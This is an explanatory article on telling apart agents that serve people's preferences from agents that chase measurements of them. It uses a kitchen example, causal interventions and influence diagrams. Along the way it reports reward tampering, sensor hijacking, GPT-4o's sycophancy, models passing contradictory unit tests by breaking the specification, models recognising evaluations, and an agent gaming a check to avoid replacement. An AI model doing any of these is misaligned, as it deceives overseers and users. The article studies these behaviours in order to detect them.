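# Testing whether an agent acts on people's preferences or on measurements of them

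## What is the difference between acting on a preference and acting on a measurement of it?

Systems that serve people can rarely observe directly what those people want, so they rely on measurements such as star ratings, clicks, questionnaire answers, or the score a checking program gives a piece of code. An agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, can use these measurements in two ways. It may aim to give people what they want and use the measurements to find out what that is, or it may aim to get favorable measurements. Both aims lead to the same actions as long as the measurements are accurate, so a long history of good service doesn't show which aim an agent has. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have developed experiments, causal diagrams and training objectives that bear on this question.

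Here, a *preference* is what a person wants, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A *measurement* is the process that records a preference or checks an outcome, and a *reading* is the value that process returns.

### The cook and the questionnaire

An assistant cooks dinner for someone who wants either fish or beans. Before any evidence, the probability is 0.7 that the diner wants fish and 0.3 that they want beans. Each evening the diner fills in a questionnaire, and its reading is correct 90% of the time, whichever dish the diner wants.

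The assistant in the kitchen could be one of two kinds. The *preference-directed agent* tries to make a dinner that matches what the diner wants, and it uses the reading only as evidence of that. The *measurement-directed agent* tries to make a dinner that matches the reading, whatever the diner wants.

The measurement-directed agent has nothing to work out. It cooks what is on the form. The preference-directed agent has to ask how likely the form is to be right, and Bayes' rule answers that. A reading of "beans" can come about because the diner wants beans and the form is correct (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or because the diner wants fish and the form is wrong (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). So

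$$P(\text{wants beans} \mid \text{"beans"}) = \frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.07} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79.$$

The same calculation for a reading of "fish" gives 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. Whichever dish the form names is more likely to be the preferred one, so the preference-directed agent also cooks it.

The two assistants also make the same mistakes. In a typical hundred dinners, the form is wrong ten times. On seven of those evenings the diner wanted fish and the reading was "beans", and on the other three it was the other way round. Both assistants cook the wrong dish on all ten. An observer with a log of every reading, every dish and the diner's true wish each night could not tell from it which assistant was cooking. This result does not depend on the form being exactly 90% accurate. If the form is correct with probability *q*, the preference-directed agent follows a "beans" reading whenever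 0.3*q* is greater than 0.7(1 − *q*), which holds for any accuracy above 70%.

### Evidence and target

If the reading changes from "fish" to "beans", both assistants change the dish. Showing that a system's behaviour follows its ratings or scores therefore proves very little, because a system devoted to its users would also follow them as long as they were informative. One assistant uses the reading as evidence of what the person wants, while the other aims at the reading itself. This difference shows only when the reading stops being evidence, as it would if the questionnaire broke and returned the same answer every night.

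Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast into the quantity that each kind of agent maximises. Let *a* be an action, *s* the resulting state of the world, *r* the reward the agent receives and *u*(*s*) how good the state really is. Write 𝔼 for an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. A reward-maximising agent and a "utility agent" then value an action as follows:

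$$\text{Value}_{\text{reward}}(a)=\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid a\,] \qquad\qquad \text{Value}_{\text{utility}}(a)=\mathbb{E}[\,u(s) \mid a\,]$$

The left side averages the reward *r*, which does not appear on the right. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable reward-maximiser tries to win, just as a utility agent would. A sufficiently capable one notices that it could modify its sensors to always report 1, while the utility agent still needs a won position on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare the reward-maximiser's choice to entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its occupants the most pleasant delusions but leaves them useless in the real world.

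The right-hand formula requires somebody to supply *u*, and nobody knows how to write *u* down for an aim like making people happy. The agent therefore still needs readings, as evidence about *u*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even the reward function a designer writes as only an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In his slides for a conference talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) applies this idea to tampering. If a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward, then an agent that hijacks the signal only loses information. For example, a preference-directed cook that fills in the questionnaire itself learns nothing about whether people liked dinner.

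### Rewards as readings

This problem arises in modern AI systems through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and changes to get higher rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for the company's chat models. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them according to several reward signals. These ratings are all measurements, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

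Where the readings come from varies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three arrangements. With human feedback, people usually compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against the predictions, so that its reward is a reading of a reading. In mathematics and coding a program can check an answer against a known solution. That makes the check much more reliable but still leaves someone to decide what else to reward, such as style or length. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that another language model applies as judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as a weighted sum,

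$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where *s* is the judge's score on criterion *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. A response that satisfies the judge on every line earns full marks, including when the rubric left out the thing the user needed.

A *grader* is whatever assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a reward model in training, an evaluation script in testing or a monitor in deployment. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *observed reward*, which is the score the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which would encourage the agent to do the task the user wants done.

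Training on readings does not by itself make an agent measurement-directed, because a model can pick up habits that score well without ever representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. But training does not rule out a measurement-directed agent either, because the data fit acting on the preference and acting on the measurement equally well. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, make this point about an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. When people send a large reward to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

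The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the same argument with a magic box. The box displays a number for how good the world is, and the agent sees the display through a camera. All its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one its reward follows, the agent would have to put something between the box and the camera, such as a piece of paper with a different number on it. It would then find that its reward follows the camera. This assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong prior belief about which number its reward follows and that it can run the experiment without giving up much. The argument wouldn't apply to an agent built with a firm enough prior. But even without these assumptions, the agent's history is as uninformative as the observer's log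 of dinners until something comes between the box and the camera.

### Where the two agents part

The difference matters in practice when the measurements are wrong or missing, or when the agent can influence them.

Measurements of people's preferences are often wrong, even when no one is scheming. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that leaves out the key points. A larger case occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model,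 though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Several measurements can therefore agree and still all fail to detect the same problem. The episode does not show what GPT-4o was aiming at, since a model can learn to flatter without any concept of thumbs-up clicks.

When readings are missing, a preference-directed agent falls back on what it already knows. In the kitchen example, it serves fish, which is right 70% of the time. A measurement-directed agent has no such fallback, because its aim has no defined value without a reading. Højmark and colleagues make this point about models that track a grader's approval: without the grader, nothing ties their behaviour to what the developers intended. If a measurement-directed cook can influence the measurement, it gains by filling in the form itself or by changing the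 diner's tastes to suit the kitchen.

More training of the usual kind may not help. The standard remedy for a model that relies on the wrong cue is to add training cases in which following the cue doesn't achieve the goal. This works when the cue is something like background colour, but not when it is the grader's own judgment, because the grader also marks the new cases. A model that predicts the grader competently scores as highly on them as one that shares the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern about safety evaluations, which also have graders.

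### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

If a log of ordinary behaviour cannot distinguish the agents, someone has to change something and observe the result. Such a test can be described with a *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the kitchen, the preference influences the reading, the reading influences the dish, and the preference and the dish together determine whether the diner is satisfied. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses a similar graph for human feedback on language models, in which a person assigns two responses rewards that nobody can observe, and those rewards determine the label that enters the data.

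Each node also has a rule for how it responds to its parents, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a local mechanism. An *intervention* replaces one mechanism and leaves the others alone. The notation do(*X* = *x*) means that someone has set *X* to *x* from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a garden sprinkler in *Causality*. Turning it on today makes the grass greener tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does nothing to the sprinkler today. A *counterfactual* is about how a single case that has already happened would have gone if one variable had been different.

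Three questions about fish show how far apart these can be:

- Among the evenings when the assistant served fish, how often was the diner satisfied? About 95% of the time, because the assistant serves fish only after a "fish" reading.
- How often would the diner be satisfied if someone ordered the kitchen to serve fish every night, regardless of the form? 70%. The order has cut the dish off from the reading, so the reading no longer helps.
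- Last night the assistant served beans and the diner was disappointed. Would fish have been better? Certainly. The disappointment reveals that the diner wanted fish, and the answer comes from keeping that fact fixed, changing the dish and working out the result.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used interventions to distinguish two agents that looked the same. The agents moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar and a floor of either grass or sand. In the ordinary mazes, each floor type always came with the same pill position. The researchers trained agent A only on those mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. When they only observed the agents, both went to a pill on the left with probability 0.996. When they set the pill's position independently of the floor,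 B still reached it with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536. When they set the floor instead, A's choice followed it almost every time, while B's followed it at roughly chance.

The arithmetic explains A's score. Write *T* for the end the agent chooses, *R* for the pill's position and *F* for the floor:

$$P(T{=}\text{left}\mid do(R{=}\text{left}))=\sum_f P(T{=}\text{left}\mid F{=}f,R{=}\text{left})\,P(F{=}f).$$

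If we only observed *R* = left, the last factor would be *P*(*F* = *f* | *R* = left), which puts all the weight on the floor that normally accompanies a left-hand pill. The intervention instead weights the floors by their overall frequency, about half each. A goes to the pill on one floor and away from it on the other, so it succeeds about half the time.

Deciding which variable to change is harder in the kitchen than in the maze, because the maze agents could see the pill, whereas neither cook ever sees the preference. It also matters whether the agent knows about the change. Hammond and colleagues' gardener can choose a different policy for the sprinkler only if someone tells him about the intervention on the grass before he decides. Similarly, a cook who doesn't know that someone has swapped the forms will keep following them, whatever the cook's aim.

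### Preferences that are not there to be missed

Giving the preference its own node in the causal graph assumes there is a fact about what the diner wants, which a measurement can get right or wrong. In the discussion under Hammond and colleagues' post, one participant observes that intervening on a variable requires a well-defined way of setting it. The assumption seems safe for the diner's preference about fish and beans, but it is open to dispute for a question such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful.

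Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply sixty years of behavioural research to the people who rate AI outputs. Survey respondents often answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and their answers months apart can look close to random. People also form preferences on the spot, and may choose A over B in a direct comparison but then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The recorded "preference" therefore depended heavily on whose answers were counted. This doesn't prove that the removed raters had no preferences, since inconsistent raters may differ from the others in ways besides consistency. A rater who always takes "helpful" to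 mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even though their ratings measure something other than what the developers intended.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a different objection. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are only proxies for values and the wrong thing to aim at. If so, the preference-directed agent treats preferences much as the measurement-directed agent treats readings, and we can also ask whether an agent acts on people's values or on their preferences.

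The distinction still holds where a preference is stable, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response involve stable preferences. But if the diner had no view about dinner until filling in the form, or if the cook's own efforts have since changed the diner's mind, it may be unclear what it would mean for the reading to be wrong. An experiment that relies on wrong readings therefore has to start from cases where this is clear.

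## Which interventions can tell the two apart?

An experimenter can change the diner's wish, the form, the connection between them, or what the cook believes about that connection. Only changing the cook's belief separates a preference-directed cook from a measurement-directed one. The comparison also needs a third cook, because training can produce a system with neither aim. This *habitual cook* has learned to make whatever dish the form names, regardless of what it hears about the diner or the form.

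### Four changes in the kitchen

| What the experimenter changes | Preference-directed cook | Measurement-directed cook | Habitual cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner now wants beans, but the form still reads "fish" | fish | fish | fish |
| The form now reads "beans", but the diner still wants fish | beans | beans | beans |
| The form sticks on "beans", and nobody tells the cook | beans | beans | beans |
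| The form works and reads "beans", but the cook believes that a coin toss fills it in | fish | beans | beans |

None of the first three rows distinguishes the cooks. The first looks like the obvious test, but the cooks can't see what the diner wants, so a change of mind that isn't recorded on the form doesn't affect what they make. In the second row, all three cooks follow the form, each for a different reason. In the third, the diner gets the right dinner only 30% of the time, whichever cook makes it.

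In the fourth row, the form works as usual, but the experimenter falsely tells the cook that a coin toss fills it in. The preference-directed cook believes this, ignores the form and serves fish every night, which lowers its success from 90% to 70%. The other two cooks behave as before, so the diner is better off with them.

The measurement-directed cook and the habitual cook still behave alike, and separating them requires changing a different belief. Suppose the kitchen receives a copy of the form, and the cook learns that tonight's copier has swapped the two words. A copy marked "fish" now means that the reading is "beans". The habitual cook still makes fish. The measurement-directed cook switches to beans because it wants to match the reading, not the copy. The preference-directed cook also switches, because a reading of "beans" is still good evidence.

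*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls an intervention *pre-policy* if agents learn of it before they settle on a rule for choosing, and *post-policy* if it comes afterwards, when they can no longer adapt. Making the form stick is post-policy if the cook doesn't know about it and pre-policy if the cook is warned first. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to interventions that only some of the agents can see. The kitchen example requires this extension because the cook has to know about the fault but the diner must not, since a diner who knew could tell the cook the order directly.

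### The stuck questionnaire

The experimenter doesn't have to lie to the cook. It is enough to jam the questionnaire so that it always returns "beans", and say so. The reading is then equally likely whichever dish the diner wants, and Bayes' rule returns the probability the cook started with:

$$P(\text{wants beans}\mid\text{"beans"})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 1}=0.3.$$

The preference-directed cook makes fish, which pleases the diner with probability 0.7. The measurement-directed cook makes beans, which always match the form but please the diner with probability 0.3. If nobody had mentioned the fault, both cooks would have made beans.

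Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the same situation with a weather reporter. An AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, and it learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed on "no wind". If observations from a second station determine its score, a capable system stops repeating the report and answers from its prior expectation of wind or from the other instruments' readings. The second station matters because a system scored against the jammed gauge would do best to keep answering "no wind".

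The answer the form sticks on also matters. If it sticks on "fish", every cook makes fish, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The stuck reading has to differ from what a preference-directed agent would choose without any reading, so the experimenter needs some idea of what that agent would choose.

The cook also has to believe the announcement, though not completely. Let *b* be the probability it gives to the form being stuck on "beans", before it looks at tonight's reading. When the reading turns out to be "beans", the preference-directed cook switches to fish if

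$$0.7\,[\,b+0.1(1-b)\,]\;>\;0.3\,[\,b+0.9(1-b)\,],$$

which simplifies to *b* > 1/3. Each side is the probability that the diner wants that dish and the form reads "beans", either because it has jammed or in the ordinary way. A cook that gives the announcement one chance in four of being true will go on making beans, however devoted it is to the diner.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

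Coding tasks can break the link between preference and measurement in a way the agent can see. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used tasks that came with a written specification and unit tests, small programs that check the code. They altered the tests to contradict the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating it, and told agents to stop and report any flawed test instead of writing code to get past it. When the researchers changed one expected answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of the smaller, single-file problems.

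These rates can't be read as a count of measurement-directed agents, because an agent that is unsure what someone wants can behave like one that doesn't care. On a version of the single-file problems, changing the wording of the instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and that of OpenAI's o3 from above 85% to 33%. The loosest wording asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No code could do both, so even an agent that cared only about the user's wishes had to guess which half of the request mattered more.

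Doubt about what the user wants explains less of the cheating under the strictest wording. GPT-5 still passed 54% of the software-project tasks in which the tests demanded two different answers to the same question, and it is hard to imagine a user who wants a model to pass such tests. When Zhong and colleagues let the model hand a faulty task to a human, the figure fell to 9%, so a lot of the cheating depended on the model having no other way to finish. The remaining cheating could come from an agent that aims to pass tests or from a habit of making tests pass, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

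### When the agent suspects a test

Telling an agent that a measurement is broken may also give it evidence that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could also detect this difference in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

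Suspicion can push either cook away from its predicted dish. A preference-directed cook that suspects the announcement is a trick may put the chance of a real fault below one third and so make beans. A measurement-directed cook that thinks an inspector is watching may make fish, because the inspector's verdict is now the reading it wants. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts of the second kind of behavior, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. In one, the model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, the model believed a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

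It isn't clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If models can spot tests, that is at least a reason to distrust a result that depends on a conspicuous announcement. Højmark and colleagues avoid the announcement by finetuning the new belief into the model. In a kitchen, the experimenter could let the form jam every few weeks for ordinary reasons, so that the test night looks like the other nights when it jams.

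### Offering a direct look

A second test leaves the questionnaire working. After the cook has seen the completed questionnaire, the experimenter offers it reliable information about what the diner wants. The value of that information is how much it raises the cook's highest achievable probability of success. The preference-directed cook succeeds with probability 0.90 by following the questionnaire and 1.00 with the information, so the information is worth 0.10 to it. The information is worth nothing to the measurement-directed cook, because that cook already matches the questionnaire every time.

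Offering a free look proves little, because a cook that gains nothing from looking also loses nothing by accepting. The cook should have to give something up to look, and the right amount depends on the reading. After "fish", the preference-directed cook is already about 95% sure, so a look adds only 0.05 to its chance of a successful dinner. After "beans", it is 79% sure, and a look adds 0.21. Suppose the cook must give up a tenth of the value of a successful dinner to look. The preference-directed cook then accepts after "beans" and declines after "fish". This pattern is stronger evidence than willingness to give something up for a look, which might come from curiosity alone.

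The offer also has to come after the form arrives. If the cooks must start dinner before then, the measurement-directed cook has to guess what will be on the form. Always making fish would match it with probability 0.66, while a cook that knows the diner's wish can predict it with probability 0.90. The look is then worth 0.24 to the measurement-directed cook and 0.30 to the preference-directed one, so both will want it. A causal graph can show whether a variable could be worth seeing, even without the probabilities.

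The experimenter can also skip the sale and show the cook the diner's wish. On one night in ten the wish will contradict the form, and the experimenter can tell from the dish which of the two the cook follows. This makes the first row of the table informative, because the cook can now see a change in the preference. Zhong and colleagues did something similar when they gave agents a specification that contradicted the tests.

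### Intention as a response to guarantees

These tests share an idea that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns into a definition of intention. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have a reason to spare the garage if the money were guaranteed, but not if only the car's destruction were, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

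In the kitchen example, we can tell the two cooks apart by guaranteeing one outcome and seeing whether the cook still consults the form. If the diner will be happy with any dish, the preference-directed cook no longer has a reason to consult the form, but the measurement-directed cook still does. If a clerk will record that the dish matches the form whatever is served, only the measurement-directed cook loses that reason.

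The formal version compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing, with an alternative π̂. It holds when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{\,Y_\pi|W}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it expects from π̂ if, in a chosen set of situations *W*, the outcomes *Y* take the values they would have had under π. Ward and colleagues also require *Y* and *W* to be as small as possible, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

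The preference-directed cook follows the form and succeeds with probability 0.90, while serving fish every night would succeed with probability 0.70. If the diner's satisfaction were guaranteed only on nights when the diner wants beans and the form correctly says so, which have probability 0.27, serving fish every night would succeed with probability 0.97 and beat following the form. The cook therefore intended to satisfy the diner on those nights. The same is true of nights when the diner wants fish and the form is right. If satisfaction were guaranteed only on those nights, serving beans every night would succeed with probability 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93, which also beats following the form. The cook therefore intended to satisfy the diner on every night that went well. Guaranteeing a match with the form adds nothing to this cook's utility, so the match was a by-product.

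This definition refers to the agent's own utility and its own picture of the world, and an experimenter usually has neither. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. They describe an agent as a map Γ from interventions to policies: tell it how the world has changed, and it returns a rule for acting in that world. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the original situation, the agent *behaviourally intends* the outcomes *Y* when fixing them changes its policy,

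$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M})\neq\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_\pi|W}),$$

again with *Y* and *W* as small as possible. Nobody has to know the agent's utility function to check this. The map also has the cook's knowledge of the intervention built in, since Γ takes the intervention as its input.

The two versions coincide if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention, and it must choose the alternative policy π̂ unless another policy has strictly higher expected utility. Suppose the agent did not intend the outcomes in the first sense. Then its original policy π has strictly higher expected utility than π̂ has when the outcomes are fixed at the values π would have produced. Fixing them at those values does not change the utility of π, so π is still better and an optimal agent will not switch to π̂. If the agent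 did intend the outcomes, π̂ is at least as good as π once they are fixed. An optimal agent switches if π̂ is better. If the two are equal, it could choose either, so the second condition is needed to make it switch.

Ties are common in practice. When the diner will be happy with anything, every dish is equally good, and a preference-directed cook might keep following the form because it has no reason to stop. An experimenter who saw this would wrongly conclude that the cook never cared about the diner. Making the cook put in a little effort to read the form, such as walking down the corridor, would break the tie.

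Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to two agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained only on such levels, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. In a conversational example, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended chewing an aspirin, as one would expect if its first answer was meant to get the user medical help.

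### When good readings are a means to something else

A cook may want its dishes to match the form only as a means to something else. Suppose the form is stuck on "beans" tonight, engineers will repair it tomorrow, and management replaces any cook whose dish doesn't match. The replacement would pick dishes at random and be right half the time. If a preference-directed cook makes beans tonight, it lowers the diner's chance of a good dinner from 0.7 to 0.3, but it keeps its job and so raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9 on every later night. If at least two later nights are affected, the cook makes beans and fails the stuck-questionnaire test, even though it cares only about the diner.

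*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9, and the floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended only 75% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts heading left once it has had time to learn this. It also adapts if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

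The mouse therefore responds to changes in what determines its position, but this doesn't establish that it cares where it stands. To test that, Kenton and colleagues remove the position's effect on whether the mouse gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. An agent that valued the position for its own sake would have kept adapting.

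The same cut can be made in the kitchen by having the management announce that it will ignore tonight's mismatches. A preference-directed cook that had been making beans to protect its job now makes fish. A cook that values the match itself still makes beans. A cook that only wanted to stay employed has no reason to prefer either dish, so its choice tonight reveals little. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, the last two cooks are both reward-seekers, because both act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards as long as somebody is grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks approval as a means has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect what it cares about.

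The cut only helps if the experimenter has thought of the right consequence. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model omits the variable an agent values, the procedure labels that variable's direct causes as the goal. So an experimenter who doesn't know about the replacement rule, and whose diagram ends at the record of matches, will conclude that the cook values matches.

Their definition also explains the habitual cook. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the system that includes its designer is, because the designer would have built a different thermostat for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished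 policy no longer adapts. A habitual cook therefore has no aims, though the training process that produced it may have favoured matching the form above everything else. Ward and colleagues argue that language models are a partial exception, because they adapt to information in the prompt.

### Cooks that are mistaken

A preference-directed agent acts on what it believes people want, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose a cook thinks the diner wants beans with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.3. The cook is told that the order form is stuck on "beans", believes this and ignores the form, but still makes beans because it thinks the diner probably wants them. Since the dish matches the form, the experimenter wrongly records the cook as measurement-directed.

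Running the test both ways fixes this case. The experimenter jams the form on "beans" some nights and on "fish" others, and tells the cook each time that it is jammed. The mistaken cook makes beans every night, because it knows the reading is uninformative and has no reason to change its mind. The measurement-directed cook makes whichever dish the form shows, even though it also knows the reading is uninformative. The cook should also know that a coin toss decided where the form would stick. Otherwise it might reasonably guess that the form had jammed on the diner's last honest answer.

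Other mistakes are harder to catch. A cook that believes the form never errs will refuse to pay to see the diner's wish, even if it cares only about the diner. Showing it the wish for free would expose its error, unless it also distrusts what it sees. A measurement-directed cook will make fish if it wrongly thinks that the management keeps a second, working form. An experimenter can check for such beliefs by asking the cook to predict how each dinner will be received, but this works only if the cook answers honestly, and proofs exist that behaviour cannot always settle such questions.

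Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4. A user asked it to translate a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. The user would now know how to make C-4 whatever GPT-4 did, and its behaviour changed, so a naive reading of the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case the added sentence changed more than its beliefs about the intended outcome. Or it may have already known, and the explicit mention led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. The definition works only if the experimenter's causal model matches the agent's, and adding a sentence to a prompt rarely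 changes only one variable. Announcing that a questionnaire is stuck has the same weakness.

### Scoring rival aims

A single response can have several explanations, so it may be better to test how well each candidate aim predicts a whole record of behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a given utility function, they build a range of predicted policies, from perfectly competent to random, and choose the one that best predicts what the agent did. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the agent's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing. With two options and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 0.69. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for wanting cheese, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

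On ordinary nights both cooks score 0.69 for both aims, which restates the original problem. Suppose instead that half the nights are ordinary and on the other half the cook knows that the form has stuck on "beans". The scores then come apart:

| | Aim: satisfy the diner | Aim: match the form |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-directed cook | 0.69 | 0 |
| Measurement-directed cook | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The test needs a mixture of stuck nights and other nights, because MacDermott and colleagues count an agent that consistently works against a goal as just as directed at it as one that pursues it. On stuck nights alone, the preference-directed cook would never match the form, so it would get the full score of 0.69 for the goal of matching it.

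Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score measures something objective. They argue that it reflects how well a formal model fits a system, and depends on how the modeller describes the goal. The main difficulty they raise is granularity: behaviour rarely distinguishes wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, a cook that makes fish when the form is stuck might want to please the diner or to match what a working form would have said. Telling these aims apart would take a night when the cook sees what the diner wants and knows that a working form would have got it wrong, because otherwise both aims lead to the same dish when the form is stuck.

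## What does a causal influence diagram show about an agent's incentives?

The kitchen tests all try to infer what a cook wants from what it does. A *causal influence diagram* (CID) instead takes an aim as given and shows what an agent with that aim could gain from knowing or influencing each variable. A tester who suspects an agent of having one of two aims can draw a diagram for each and look for differences. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines four incentives that a tester can check for in such a diagram without knowing any probabilities.

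### From a causal graph to an influence diagram

A CID is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A *decision node* represents a choice the agent makes, a *utility node* represents a quantity it tries to maximize, and *chance nodes* represent everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision node is an *information link*, meaning the agent sees that variable before it chooses. The other arrows have their usual causal meaning.

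*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example about measurement. A program recommends how many calories someone should eat to get fit. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the program can't observe, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, the recommendation is the decision node and fitness is the utility node. Activity influences both the step count and fitness, the recommendation influences fitness, and an information link runs from the step count to the recommendation.

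The numbers belong to the diagram's underlying *structural causal influence model*. Every chance and utility node in this model has a function that computes its value from its parents and one random input of its own. These random inputs are independent and are the only source of chance in the model. A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

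In the kitchen, the questionnaire might record the diner's wish but swap the two dishes by mistake 10% of the time. Or it might record the wish 80% of the time, return "fish" regardless of the wish 10% of the time, and return "beans" regardless the other 10%. Both versions are right 90% of the time for each wish, so no experiment that sets the wish and counts the readings could tell them apart. Suppose the diner wanted fish one evening and the questionnaire read "beans". If the diner had wanted beans instead, the first version would have read "fish", while the second would still have read "beans". *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) makes the same point with two models of a garden sprinkler. The causal model needs functions because two of the four incentives are defined by counterfactuals, and probabilities alone don't settle counterfactuals like this one.

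### Value of information

Influence only travels forward along an arrow, but information travels both ways, since wet ground is evidence of rain. *D-separation* is a rule for working out from the graph whether learning one variable could tell you anything about another, given what you already know. You take each path between the two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and check the nodes along it:

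- If the path runs straight through a node (A → B → C), or the node is a common cause (A ← B → C), information gets through unless you already know B.
- If two arrows meet at a node (A → B ← C), information gets through only if you know B or something that B influences.

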